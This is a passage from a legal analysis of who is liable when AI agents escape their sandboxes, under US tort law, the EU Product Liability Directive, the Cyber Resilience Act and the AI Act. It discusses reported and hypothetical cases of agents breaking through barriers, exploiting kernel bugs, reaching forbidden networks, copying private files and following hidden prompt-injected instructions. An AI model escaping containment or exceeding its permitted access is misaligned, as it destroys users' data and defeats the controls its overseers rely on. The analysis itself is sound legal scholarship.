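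The second route matters more for companies that work closely with the vendor. A sandbox company whose engineers helped decide which folders an agent could open might be liable for the resulting harm even if its own code had no bug. Under the Restatement's comments, merely building a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough to make a supplier liable this way.

The largest component of many agents is the AI model, which most vendors buy from a lab. If the lab's training has given the model a tendency to break through barriers when a task gets difficult, a claimant could reasonably call that a defect in the component itself, and the lab is better placed than any vendor to detect it. The lab might respond that a general-purpose model used in thousands of products is like sand or gravel, whose supplier is generally not responsible for unsuitable uses. That comparison is weaker when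 the harm comes from a tendency the model learned in training, because raw materials have no comparable behavior.

Component law also assumes that parts behave predictably. A valve does roughly the same thing in every machine, so the assembler can test the combination before selling it. An agent may behave differently in two identical sandboxes, and may spend hours looking for a weakness in the component beside it. This makes the combination harder to test, but probably increases the vendor's responsibility, because the vendor chose to combine an unpredictable agent with parts whose makers had not expected one.

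### Whether software is a product

The component parts doctrine helps a claimant only if the court treats software as a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a book about mushrooms were not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be. Another appeals court held in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that a formula for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

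Judges have recently become more willing to apply product law to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. That distinction should help claimants harmed by an agent that escapes its sandbox, because a sandbox's failure to contain an agent is a design problem and has little to do with ideas.

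The recent cases still call for caution because they mostly concern death or injury, where courts have more sympathy for claimants than they would for a company with a large forensic bill. How the software reaches the user also matters. Cowork's desktop program, which people install on their own Macs, is more like a conventional product than its cloud version, which is more like a service. It would be strange if moving tasks to the cloud changed the applicable law, since users see nearly the same thing on their screens. Even if product law applies, section 5 covers only harm to persons or property, so a claimant with a purely financial loss has the same difficulty as in negligence.

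### Later acts and earlier mistakes

In three of these four cases, a criminal's act came between the software flaw and the harm. The law of intervening causes determines when such an act ends the responsibility of someone who made an earlier mistake. Equifax argued that it should not be liable for what hackers had done. The federal judge in Georgia rejected this argument at the first stage of the case because the consumers had plausibly alleged that Equifax could foresee the attack.

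*Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) shows the reasoning in a simpler setting. Two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from its unsecured laboratory and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and burned himself. New York's highest court held the school's operator liable. The school had to lock the chemicals away because children might take them, so a theft by children did not excuse its failure to do so.

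A sandbox exists because the agent inside it may do something harmful, so a vendor that builds one badly cannot easily call the escape an intervening cause. The vendor's position is weaker than Equifax's, because Equifax could point to outsiders who had chosen to commit a crime. US prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military over the breach. An ordinary escape involves no such outsider, and the vendor itself set the agent running for its own purposes.

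The comparison with Equifax is much closer when the harm comes from prompt injection, because a criminal attacker is again involved. But vendors have been warning their customers about prompt injection for years, so it is hard to call unforeseeable.

A supplier has more arguments against liability. JFrog could point out that the agents were OpenAI's tools, not its own, and that OpenAI later chose to resume testing after receiving warnings. But a package server should stop people from using it to reach forbidden networks, and a court might not care whether a person or an AI got through.

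Suppliers have their best argument once they have published a fix. Under section 452 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the duty to prevent a harm can sometimes shift entirely from the person who created the danger to someone else, whose failure to act then becomes a superseding cause. Courts apply this rule sparingly and consider how serious the danger is, how much the second party knows and how much time has passed. The Apache Software Foundation would have had a strong claim to this defence if sued, because Equifax had received the fix, understood the danger and had two months to act. The kernel developers could make much the same argument against a Cowork user who lost files in August 2026. The defence would not cover JFrog for the escape of 8 July, because JFrog had not yet heard of the flaw that the agents used.

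## The EU Product Liability Directive

American courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a product. In the EU, new AI agents count as products from 9 December 2026, when *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product, so a company that sells a defective agent is strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares the new position of software sellers to that of a kettle manufacturer.

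The Directive treats a program on a laptop and a service in the cloud alike, according to recital 13 (the recitals are explanations printed before the articles that help courts interpret the Directive). A vendor therefore could not avoid the rules by moving its agent to the cloud, as it perhaps could in the US. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on an agent somebody else built (Article 4(10)).

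The new rules apply to products that companies first supply or use in the EU after 8 December 2026, so anyone who lost files to Cowork in July 2026 could not use them. The original text applied the new rules to products from after 9 December and the 1985 rules to products from before 9 December, which left out products launched that day until a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Agents already on sale stay under the old rules, and lawyers disputed whether those covered software at all. An ordinary update probably does not bring an agent under the new rules, but a "substantial modification" does. This is roughly a change to what the product does that its maker had not assessed and that makes it riskier.

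### Which countries are ready

Member states must write a directive into national law, and they had until 9 December to do so for this one. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

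Germany has since transposed the directive too. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to the same report. Northern Ireland has the same deadline although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

The delays matter because a person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and since *Francovich v Italy* (1991) a victim can sometimes claim compensation from a state that failed to act. But an Austrian who loses files in January 2027 may first have to rely on a 1988 statute. Austria's draft would cover products launched after 8 December 2026, so a late law could still help victims if parliament keeps that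 date.

### Which losses count

Suppose that in 2027 a translator in Munich installs a new desktop agent with the same design as the version of Cowork that Accomplish AI tested. The agent runs in a Linux virtual machine that shares her whole disk. She gives it a folder of receipts to sort, but it escapes through a kernel bug and overwrites two other folders, one with videos of her children and one with translations for clients.

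Article 6(1)(c) covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. She can therefore claim for the videos but not for the translations. If she had used one of the videos to advertise her business, she probably could not claim for that one either, because recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. Article 6 excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop that she uses for both work and leisure is covered. Lawmakers made the rule for data stricter to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. The rule is awkward to apply to office agents, because their users often keep work and private files on the same disk.

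Her compensation may also be small. It includes the cost of recovering the files, but if she has a free backup, she may have no financial loss. If the videos are permanently lost, most of their value is sentimental, and Article 6(2) leaves it to national law whether she can get compensation for that. However, she no longer has to bear the first €500 of property damage, as she would have under the old rules.

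She would have no claim under the Directive if the agent had only read her files or leaked a password. Recital 20 distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and leaves leaks to data protection law, which provides its own right to compensation. If a thief used the password to take her money, that would be a purely financial loss, which the Directive does not cover either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

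### Whether the agent was defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what this translator believed. Among other things, it looks at how the vendor presented the product, its foreseeable use, its intended users, and whether it met the relevant cybersecurity requirements.

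A vendor that told office workers its agent could see only the folder they chose would be in a weak position. It could rightly say that everybody knows software has bugs, and argue that a kernel bug should not make every program running on Linux defective. But under recital 32, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A European court would therefore be unlikely to accept the defence that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

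The court must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose. Recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as an example. A sandbox that a supplier sells separately fits this description well. The agent exists to do office work, so its vendor could argue that the provision does not apply to the product as a whole.

Warnings help vendors less than they might in a negligence case. If the vendor had told users to assume that the agent could reach everything in their account, the warning would form part of the product's presentation and might lower expectations of safety somewhat. But under recital 31, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor that can easily limit the agent to one folder instead of the whole disk should probably not rely on a warning.

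Under Article 7(3), a later improvement, such as a switch to cloud mode, does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. But recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All copies of a software version are the same, so one user's successful claim could make the next user's case much easier.

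### Defects that arrive later

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence makes sense for a product like a kettle, which its maker cannot change after selling it. But a software vendor keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates (Article 4(5)), and Article 11(2) removes the defence for defects in software under the vendor's control. A vendor that sold a safe agent in January therefore cannot use the defence if an update in March introduces the kernel bug.

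Article 11(2) also applies when the defect is a missing security update. The Directive does not oblige anybody to publish updates, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous vulnerability open has to pay for the resulting damage. This rule would matter a great deal for a bug that already had a fix, like the one in the Cowork case. The vendor could defend itself if the user had ignored an update. But as with Cowork, updating the translator's Mac would not update the virtual machine's kernel.

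### Getting at the evidence

The translator knows her videos are gone, but she probably doesn't know which program overwrote them, let alone which bug it used. Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

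Letting litigants demand documents from each other is a considerable change in much of Europe, though it is routine in the United States. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that the Directive goes further than Belgium's existing rules. The firm also warns clients that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. An in-house lawyer's memo about whether to treat a researcher's report as a vulnerability could therefore end up in court, although judges can restrict access to trade secrets.

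Article 9 applies only between the parties to the case. If the translator sues the vendor alone, she needs another national rule to obtain the supplier's bug reports. A vendor cannot disclose logs it never kept, but if EU or national law required the product to keep them, the court will presume that the product was defective.

That is one of several presumptions in Article 10 that ease the user's burden of proof:

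| What the user shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor did not disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

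The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that overwrites videos outside its folder is fairly close to an obvious malfunction, but the vendor could argue that the user approved the action or that a different program was responsible. The presumption about typical damage depends mainly on similar past cases, of which there are few so far.

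The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove is probably the most useful to the claimant. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and spares claimants from explaining how the AI system works. Businesses are worried about the presumption, and according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a Brussels group that represents them has asked the European Commission for guidance on interpreting the presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that.

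For a well-documented escape like SharedRoot, the user might prove the defect from the researchers' publication and need a presumption only to show that the agent, rather than another program, destroyed her files. The Directive does not define causation, so a supplier could still argue before a national court that the agent would have escaped another way.

### When the flaw is in a component

Under Article 8(1), the vendor is liable for a defective component that it integrated into its product, or allowed others to integrate, much as it is for its own code. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. "Component" includes software and connected digital services, so a lab whose model powers another company's agent could also be a defendant.

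The vendor is not always liable for tools that users add themselves. Under recital 18, a vendor does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. If the translator installs a mail connector she found online, the connector's maker is liable for its bugs. If the vendor presents the connector as part of its agent, the vendor is also liable, even if another company supplies the connector. This distinction will often matter because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied support a common standard for outside tools.

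Whether a supplier is liable to the user, and whether the vendor can pass on the cost, depends on what kind of supplier it is and what went wrong:

| Source of the problem | Is the supplier liable to the user? | Can the vendor recover money from the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in open-source code from outside commercial activity | No | Not under the Directive |
| Bug in a large company's commercial library | Yes | Yes, as national law allows |
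| Bug in a small company's library, with a contractual waiver | Yes | No |
| Sound library that the vendor set up unsafely | No | No |

**Open-source code.** Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Neither a volunteer who writes part of the Linux kernel nor a nonprofit that merely publishes code is a manufacturer. But according to recital 15, a vendor that builds such code into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the code. In the translator's case, the vendor would have to pay for the harm caused by the kernel bug and could not use the Directive to recover the money from the kernel developers.

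This seems harsh on a vendor that did not write the faulty code, but the vendor got the kernel for free, chose what to protect with it, and can include the cost of insurance in its prices. Volunteers could do none of this, and many would presumably stop publishing their work if they had to.

Liability is harder to determine when a company gives software away. The company may still be liable, because Article 4(7) covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 14 gives the example of software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website would also count. On that view, a company that offers a free version of Linux and sells support for it might be liable for a bug in the kernel, even though the volunteers who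 wrote the kernel are not. If a vendor substantially modifies an open-source project and sells the result, courts will probably treat the vendor as the manufacturer.

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the vendor's instructions. This defence clearly protects the maker of a non-defective software library when a vendor gives the library far too much access. It resembles the American component parts doctrine.

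The defence is much less clear when a bug and a configuration choice combine, as the library's bug and the stored password did in the photo studio. The supplier would argue that the agent was unsafe because of the password, since the bug alone could do little damage. The claimant would reply that a library that runs commands from a malformed image is defective whatever the vendor stores alongside it. Article 11(1)(f) does not provide for a partial exemption, so the court would have to choose between the two arguments.

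The claimant's argument is probably better if the vendor used the library for its normal purpose. The vendor could almost always have designed its product more cautiously, so suppliers would rarely be liable if that excused them. The supplier has a stronger case if the vendor ignored its instructions. JFrog's advice against using Anonymous Access in production would be good evidence for the supplier if a customer had turned the setting on.

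The owner's sister can collect from the vendor in either case. The dispute matters mainly to the vendor, because Article 14 gives it recourse only against others who are liable under the Directive. If the supplier's defence succeeds, the vendor loses all recourse against the supplier under that article because of its own configuration choice, and would have to rely on whatever their contract provides.

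### Paying first and recovering later

When both companies are liable, the user can recover full compensation from either of them under Article 12(1). National law determines how the companies divide the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This may be little help to someone who downloaded an agent directly from an American website, because there may be no importer or representative to sue.

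Article 13(1) prevents a defendant from reducing an injured user's compensation because a third party contributed to the harm. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability, so a vendor whose agent follows a criminal's hidden instructions still owes the full amount if the agent was defective. Only the user's own fault can reduce it, for instance if she negligently failed to install an update. A vendor might argue that a user who switched to a riskier local mode was also at fault, but it would have to explain why it offered that mode to people who could not judge the risk.

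Article 15 prohibits companies from limiting this liability towards the injured person by contract, and it prevents member states from capping it. A cap in the vendor's terms of service, like the one in Delta's contract with CrowdStrike, would therefore not limit the translator's claim. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

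Article 12(2) lets a vendor agree by contract not to seek recourse against a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put its component on the market. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, including those of partner and linked companies. JFrog, a publicly listed company, is too large to qualify.

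Despite the waiver, the user can still demand the full amount from the small supplier, which would then have to seek recourse against the vendor. A small company with a widely used library therefore needs insurance even if all its customers have signed waivers.

### Undiscovered or undiscoverable?

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company facing a claim over a zero-day vulnerability will want to use this defence.

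But a company can't escape liability merely because it didn't know about a flaw. Recital 52 refers to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", whatever the manufacturer actually knew. The EU's Court of Justice had interpreted the 1985 rules in much the same way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The court's adviser in that case suggested that a European manufacturer might be excused for not knowing about, for example, a finding that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal.

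Courts have also distinguished between an unknown danger and a known danger that is hard to find in a particular item. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, probably because of a tiny crack. The industry knew reused bottles could crack, even if no inspection could find every cracked one. An English judge took a similar approach in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where the suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C had known about the risk before any test could identify the infected bags.

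The typical zero-day resembles the cracked bottle. Every operating system developer knows that kernels contain memory errors, but not where the next one is. Such a bug can be discovered, even if no one has found it yet. The bugs that researchers' agents have found make this even harder to dispute. If an agent that anyone can buy finds a bug in a few days, the software's maker can hardly claim that science was not yet advanced enough to discover it.

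The agents that found the flaws in JFrog's product ran mostly on OpenAI's unreleased research model. A supplier like JFrog could argue that the model's abilities, like the finding in the Manchurian journal, existed but were not accessible to it. That argument would be reasonable for a flaw that only such a model could find, but it would not help if ordinary testing could have revealed the flaw. The cost of testing matters much less here than in a negligence case.

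Vendors may also lose the defence over time, because the test covers knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. For an agent with automatic updates, that period may last for years. A vulnerability that nobody could have found in 2027 may be easy to find with the tools of 2029, while the vendor still maintains the product.

One objection is that this leaves almost nothing of a defence that lawmakers chose to keep, but the defence could still apply to a new class of attack. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, which exploits the way processors guess their next instructions. Processors had worked this way for about two decades, and a manufacturer could argue that nobody could have recognised the danger in the early years. An agent might invent an equally new attack. The vendor in the translator's case would still struggle to use the defence, because it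 knew that it was sharing her whole disk.

Where she lives may also matter, because Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products.

### Victims outside the Directive

Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, so a company in Hugging Face's position cannot recover anything, including for its forensic work, rebuilt servers or staff time. The Hugging Face user whose private file OpenAI's agents copied would not have a claim either, unless the agents also damaged the original. In the photo studio case, the sister can claim for her photographs. The studio cannot claim for its order records, and neither could an owner who ran it personally rather than through a company, because the records are professional data.

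The lawmakers wanted to protect consumers, and businesses can in principle negotiate their own terms and buy insurance. That is a good reason to exclude an airline or a bank, but a less convincing one for excluding a freelance translator who accepts the same standard terms as everyone else.

The location of a test could also exclude victims. "Manufacturer" includes somebody who develops a product for their own use, and the Directive applies when a company first uses a product commercially in the EU, even if the company never sells it. An AI lab that tested an unreleased agent on European servers might therefore be liable to a private person whose files the agent destroyed. The lab would argue that an experiment is not commercial use, and that the products mentioned in recital 26 (lifts, machinery and medical devices) are rather different from an unreleased agent. If the lab ran the test in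 the US, the rule about first use in the EU would not apply.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of these victims. It proposed the directive together with the new product rules on 28 September 2022, as Wery (2022) reported in *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so that October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. They conclude that the EU has no general liability regime for AI.

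The proposal would have left national negligence law in place but made it easier to use, for companies as well as individuals. It had two main parts:

- A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.
- Once a claimant had proved a relevant breach, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful behaviour. For AI systems outside the high-risk category, this required the court to find that proving the link was excessively difficult.

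The presumption of causation might have helped Hugging Face show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But Hugging Face would still have had to prove OpenAI's negligence, and the disclosure rule would probably not have covered a research model OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI has since published much of the evidence, so the withdrawal is a greater loss for victims of companies that publish nothing.

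The proposal's supporters have not given up. The European Parliament debated the matter on 22 October 2026, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as taking a similar view. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do, and a fine under it would not compensate Hugging Face for its servers.

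### What national law leaves

Until the EU passes another law, businesses that suffer harm depend on their contracts and on national law, which the Directive leaves largely unchanged. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* reports that judges are deciding case by case how to divide responsibility between those who design AI and those who use it.

The results could differ widely between countries. Section 823(1) of Germany's Civil Code protects specific rights such as health and property, and generally does not cover purely financial loss. German appeal courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the device that stored it. That helps a company that owns its servers, but a company that rents them from a cloud provider has a harder case. French law has no general exclusion for financial loss, so Hugging Face would probably prefer to sue there if it could.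 France also makes people liable without fault for harm from things in their custody, though it is unclear whether this rule covers AI agents.

France might extend strict liability to cover damage to business property. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the 1985 rules did not prevent a country from protecting such property in a similar way. The same reasoning should apply to the new Directive, which also leaves this property outside its scope, but France had not published a draft law at the time of Reed Smith's survey.

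Businesses elsewhere usually have to prove negligence without the help of the Directive's disclosure rules. German courts have long made negligence easier to prove for people harmed by a manufacturer's product. In the fowl pest case of 1968, a farmer lost more than 4,000 chickens after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. The Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault, because only the manufacturer knew what had happened in its factory. A company could make the same argument against an agent's vendor if the agent wiped the company's own server. Hugging Face would find the argument harder to use against OpenAI, because OpenAI was running a test and had not put the agents on the market.

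## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after a product has caused harm, while the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) and AI Act set out what companies must do beforehand. A vendor that breaks either law will find it harder to defend itself in court. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. The AI Act, also from 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use and adds duties for the most capable models. As regulations, both apply directly in every member state, so Austria's delay over the Directive does not affect them.

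### Installed agents and cloud agents

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that a company supplies in the EU in the course of business, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to a summary of the guidance by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that the user downloads or installs, but usually not software that the user accesses remotely. It therefore covers a desktop agent such as Cowork, but probably not an agent that people open in a web browser. The guidance is not binding, though Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it.

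The Cyber Resilience Act covers an installed agent and some of its cloud software. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary, says remote software is part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the vendor designed it or had it designed. This applies regardless of whose servers the vendor rents. Cowork's cloud mode appears to meet both conditions, so moving tasks to the cloud would not take them outside the Act as long as users start them from the desktop program.

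Many vendors pay to use another company's model through an online service. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats ready-made online services much like third-party components. A company that builds a desktop agent on OpenAI's models would not have to make OpenAI's service comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, but it would have to check how OpenAI secures the service and to protect the agent against the service's failures.

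Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves other cloud services to the NIS2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and larger providers to manage their own security risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the final guidance still exposes the cloud parts of products to overlapping duties under these two laws.

The distinction is awkward for agents because the browser and desktop versions can look almost the same to the user. The Product Liability Directive treats both versions alike, so someone harmed by a browser agent can sue over a defect, but they probably can't cite a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act.

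### Checking and maintaining components

A vendor that builds someone else's component into its product must exercise due diligence so that the component does not compromise the product's security. Recital 34 suggests steps such as checking the component's update history, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities and running extra tests. The duty also covers open-source components that nobody sells.

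Under the European Commission's draft, the vendor should work out what its product needs from a component and then verify that the component provides it. In Cowork's case, the kernel had to keep the agent away from every file outside the chosen folder. No ordinary check in May would have found the kernel bug, but a vendor that had written down how much depended on the kernel might have shared less of the disk.

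A vendor that discovers a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share the code for any fix it has written. The maintainer can reject the fix. The vendor does not have to report problems that arise only from its own combination of parts, so the photo studio's vendor would have to tell the supplier about the bug in the conversion library but not about the stored password. The draft also excuses a vendor if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the vendor has made its own copy of an open-source component and no longer relies on the original project.

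The Act's first annex, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, contains most of the technical requirements. These matter most for an agent:

| Subject | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Release | Supply the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Default settings | Supply it in a secure configuration |
| Updates | Fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, normally free |
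| Component list | Draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside the product |
| Logs | Record relevant activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out |

The SBOM has to cover at least the top-level components, so it would show the Linux kernel in an agent's virtual machine but perhaps not a small library inside another library. Vendors do not have to publish it, but authorities can ask for it, and a victim's lawyer could probably obtain it through a court.

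Vendors must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for a shorter period if people will use the product for less time. According to Schutzwerk, a vendor may stop fixing an old version early only if users can move to the latest one without paying extra, including for new hardware. A vendor therefore could not stop fixing an old local version of its agent early if users would have to buy more expensive computers to run the latest one.

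### Dates, deadlines and fines

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Vendors must report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the vendor becomes aware |
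| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The vendor sends these reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. The vendor counts as aware once an initial assessment has given it reasonable certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the platform does not record when the vendor became aware, so the vendor has to prove this from its own files. Those files could matter in a later lawsuit about who knew what and when.

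Under Article 64 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that breaks the main security and reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for breaches of most other duties, and €5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product, which may worry a vendor more than a fine.

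A leak of personal data by an escaped agent could require separate reports under several EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would collect cybersecurity incident reports in one system. The Council of the EU was still negotiating a compromise on the reporting provisions in June 2026.

The reporting duties also apply to products already on sale. The other duties apply to these products only if the vendor substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. A vendor that adds features every month will probably make such a modification before long. But Orrick reads the guidance as not requiring an entire older product to comply after such a change. A vendor might therefore argue that its new feature must meet the Act's standards but that the shared disk it designed in 2026 need not. That argument would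 be weak if the new feature gave the agent more ways to reach the disk.

### A flaw like Cowork's in 2028

Suppose a vendor launches a desktop agent in January 2028 that copies the design of Cowork's local mode, which shares the user's whole disk with write access. On 16 June, a Linux kernel bug is listed in the public catalogue, with a fix already available. Five weeks later, researchers announce that the agent can escape.

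The European Commission's draft treats a vulnerability as known once a prominent public database lists it. The vendor may take a limited time to check whether the bug affects its product, but it should not then release a new version that contains an exploitable bug. This rule does less for existing versions, because a version enters the market when the vendor first offers it. Someone who downloads the January version in July is still getting a product that entered the market in January.

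That user has to rely on the duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay, which doesn't specify a number of days. The vendor could say it was waiting for Ubuntu's fix, but the draft allows a vendor to deal with a component's flaw in other ways, such as changing a configuration. The vendor could have stopped sharing the whole disk on the first day. An authority would probably allow it a week or two to test such a change, and be much less patient by late July.

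The researchers' announcement would not start the 24-hour reporting deadline. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission, and the researchers broke into their own computer. Schutzwerk reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency also does not count a published attack method as active exploitation if nobody has yet been seen using it. If a criminal then hid instructions in a document and used the agent to steal a customer's passwords, the vendor would have to report. It could not leave the report to the Linux developers, because the vulnerable code was in its product and somebody had exploited it there. Nobody would have to tell the Linux developers about the bug, since they had already fixed it.

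The rule works less well if the agent escapes without a criminal's involvement, because an agent trying to finish a spreadsheet is not obviously a malicious actor. The escape might count as a severe incident, since Article 14(5) covers events that damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data. But the recitals describe severe incidents mainly as attacks on the manufacturer's own development or maintenance, such as malicious code in its updates. An agent that finds a zero-day by itself could therefore fit neither category. The Commission should probably clarify this, since the warning is meant to protect other users, who are in equal danger either way. Until then, a careful vendor would report voluntarily, which the Act allows.

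A vendor also cannot report problems it does not detect. Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, and a product with the same gap in 2028 might breach the logging requirement as well.

A vendor would argue, fairly, that the Cyber Resilience Act requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security. A regulator should not treat every kernel bug as proof of bad design.

Even so, giving an office agent write access to the whole disk by default would probably not meet the Act's requirements. The Act requires vendors to limit the parts of a product open to attack and to reduce the effects of an incident, but a shared disk exposes every file as soon as one barrier fails. According to Schutzwerk, a vendor cannot show that it has dealt with a risk by citing cost or commercial strategy alone, and it cannot use a vague disclaimer to pass a design problem on to the customer. Read-only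 access would be somewhat easier to defend because the agent could not overwrite anything, but it could still read passwords.

Making the cloud the default, as Anthropic did, would improve the vendor's position but not settle the question, because local mode would still start with the whole disk shared. The Cyber Resilience Act lets a vendor and a business customer agree on less secure defaults for a tailor-made product, but that exception would not cover an agent that anyone can download.

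The vendor would assess most of this itself. Hypervisors and container systems, which create many sandboxes, are on the Act's list of important products and need an outside assessment, but an agent that contains one does not, because its core function is office work. Meeting an official EU standard creates a presumption that the product complies, but as of 27 July 2026 the Commission had not formally recognised any standard for this purpose.

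### Open-source maintainers and stewards

Duties for open-source software depend on who controls a project and who earns money from it:

| Role | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| Contributor with no control over releases | None |
| Individual who publishes software for free | None |
| Organisation that gives a project lasting support for commercial use (a "steward") | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
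| Company that charges for the software | All the duties of a manufacturer |
| Vendor that builds free code into a commercial product | All the duties of a manufacturer for its own product |

The programmers who write the Linux kernel in their spare time therefore have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. A foundation that supports such a project may be a steward, and the Apache Software Foundation, whose toolkit was behind the Equifax breach, seems to fit the description well. The European Commission confirms that authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking the Act. Recital 20 also protects sites that only host open-source packages, but that protection would not help JFrog much because it sells package server software.

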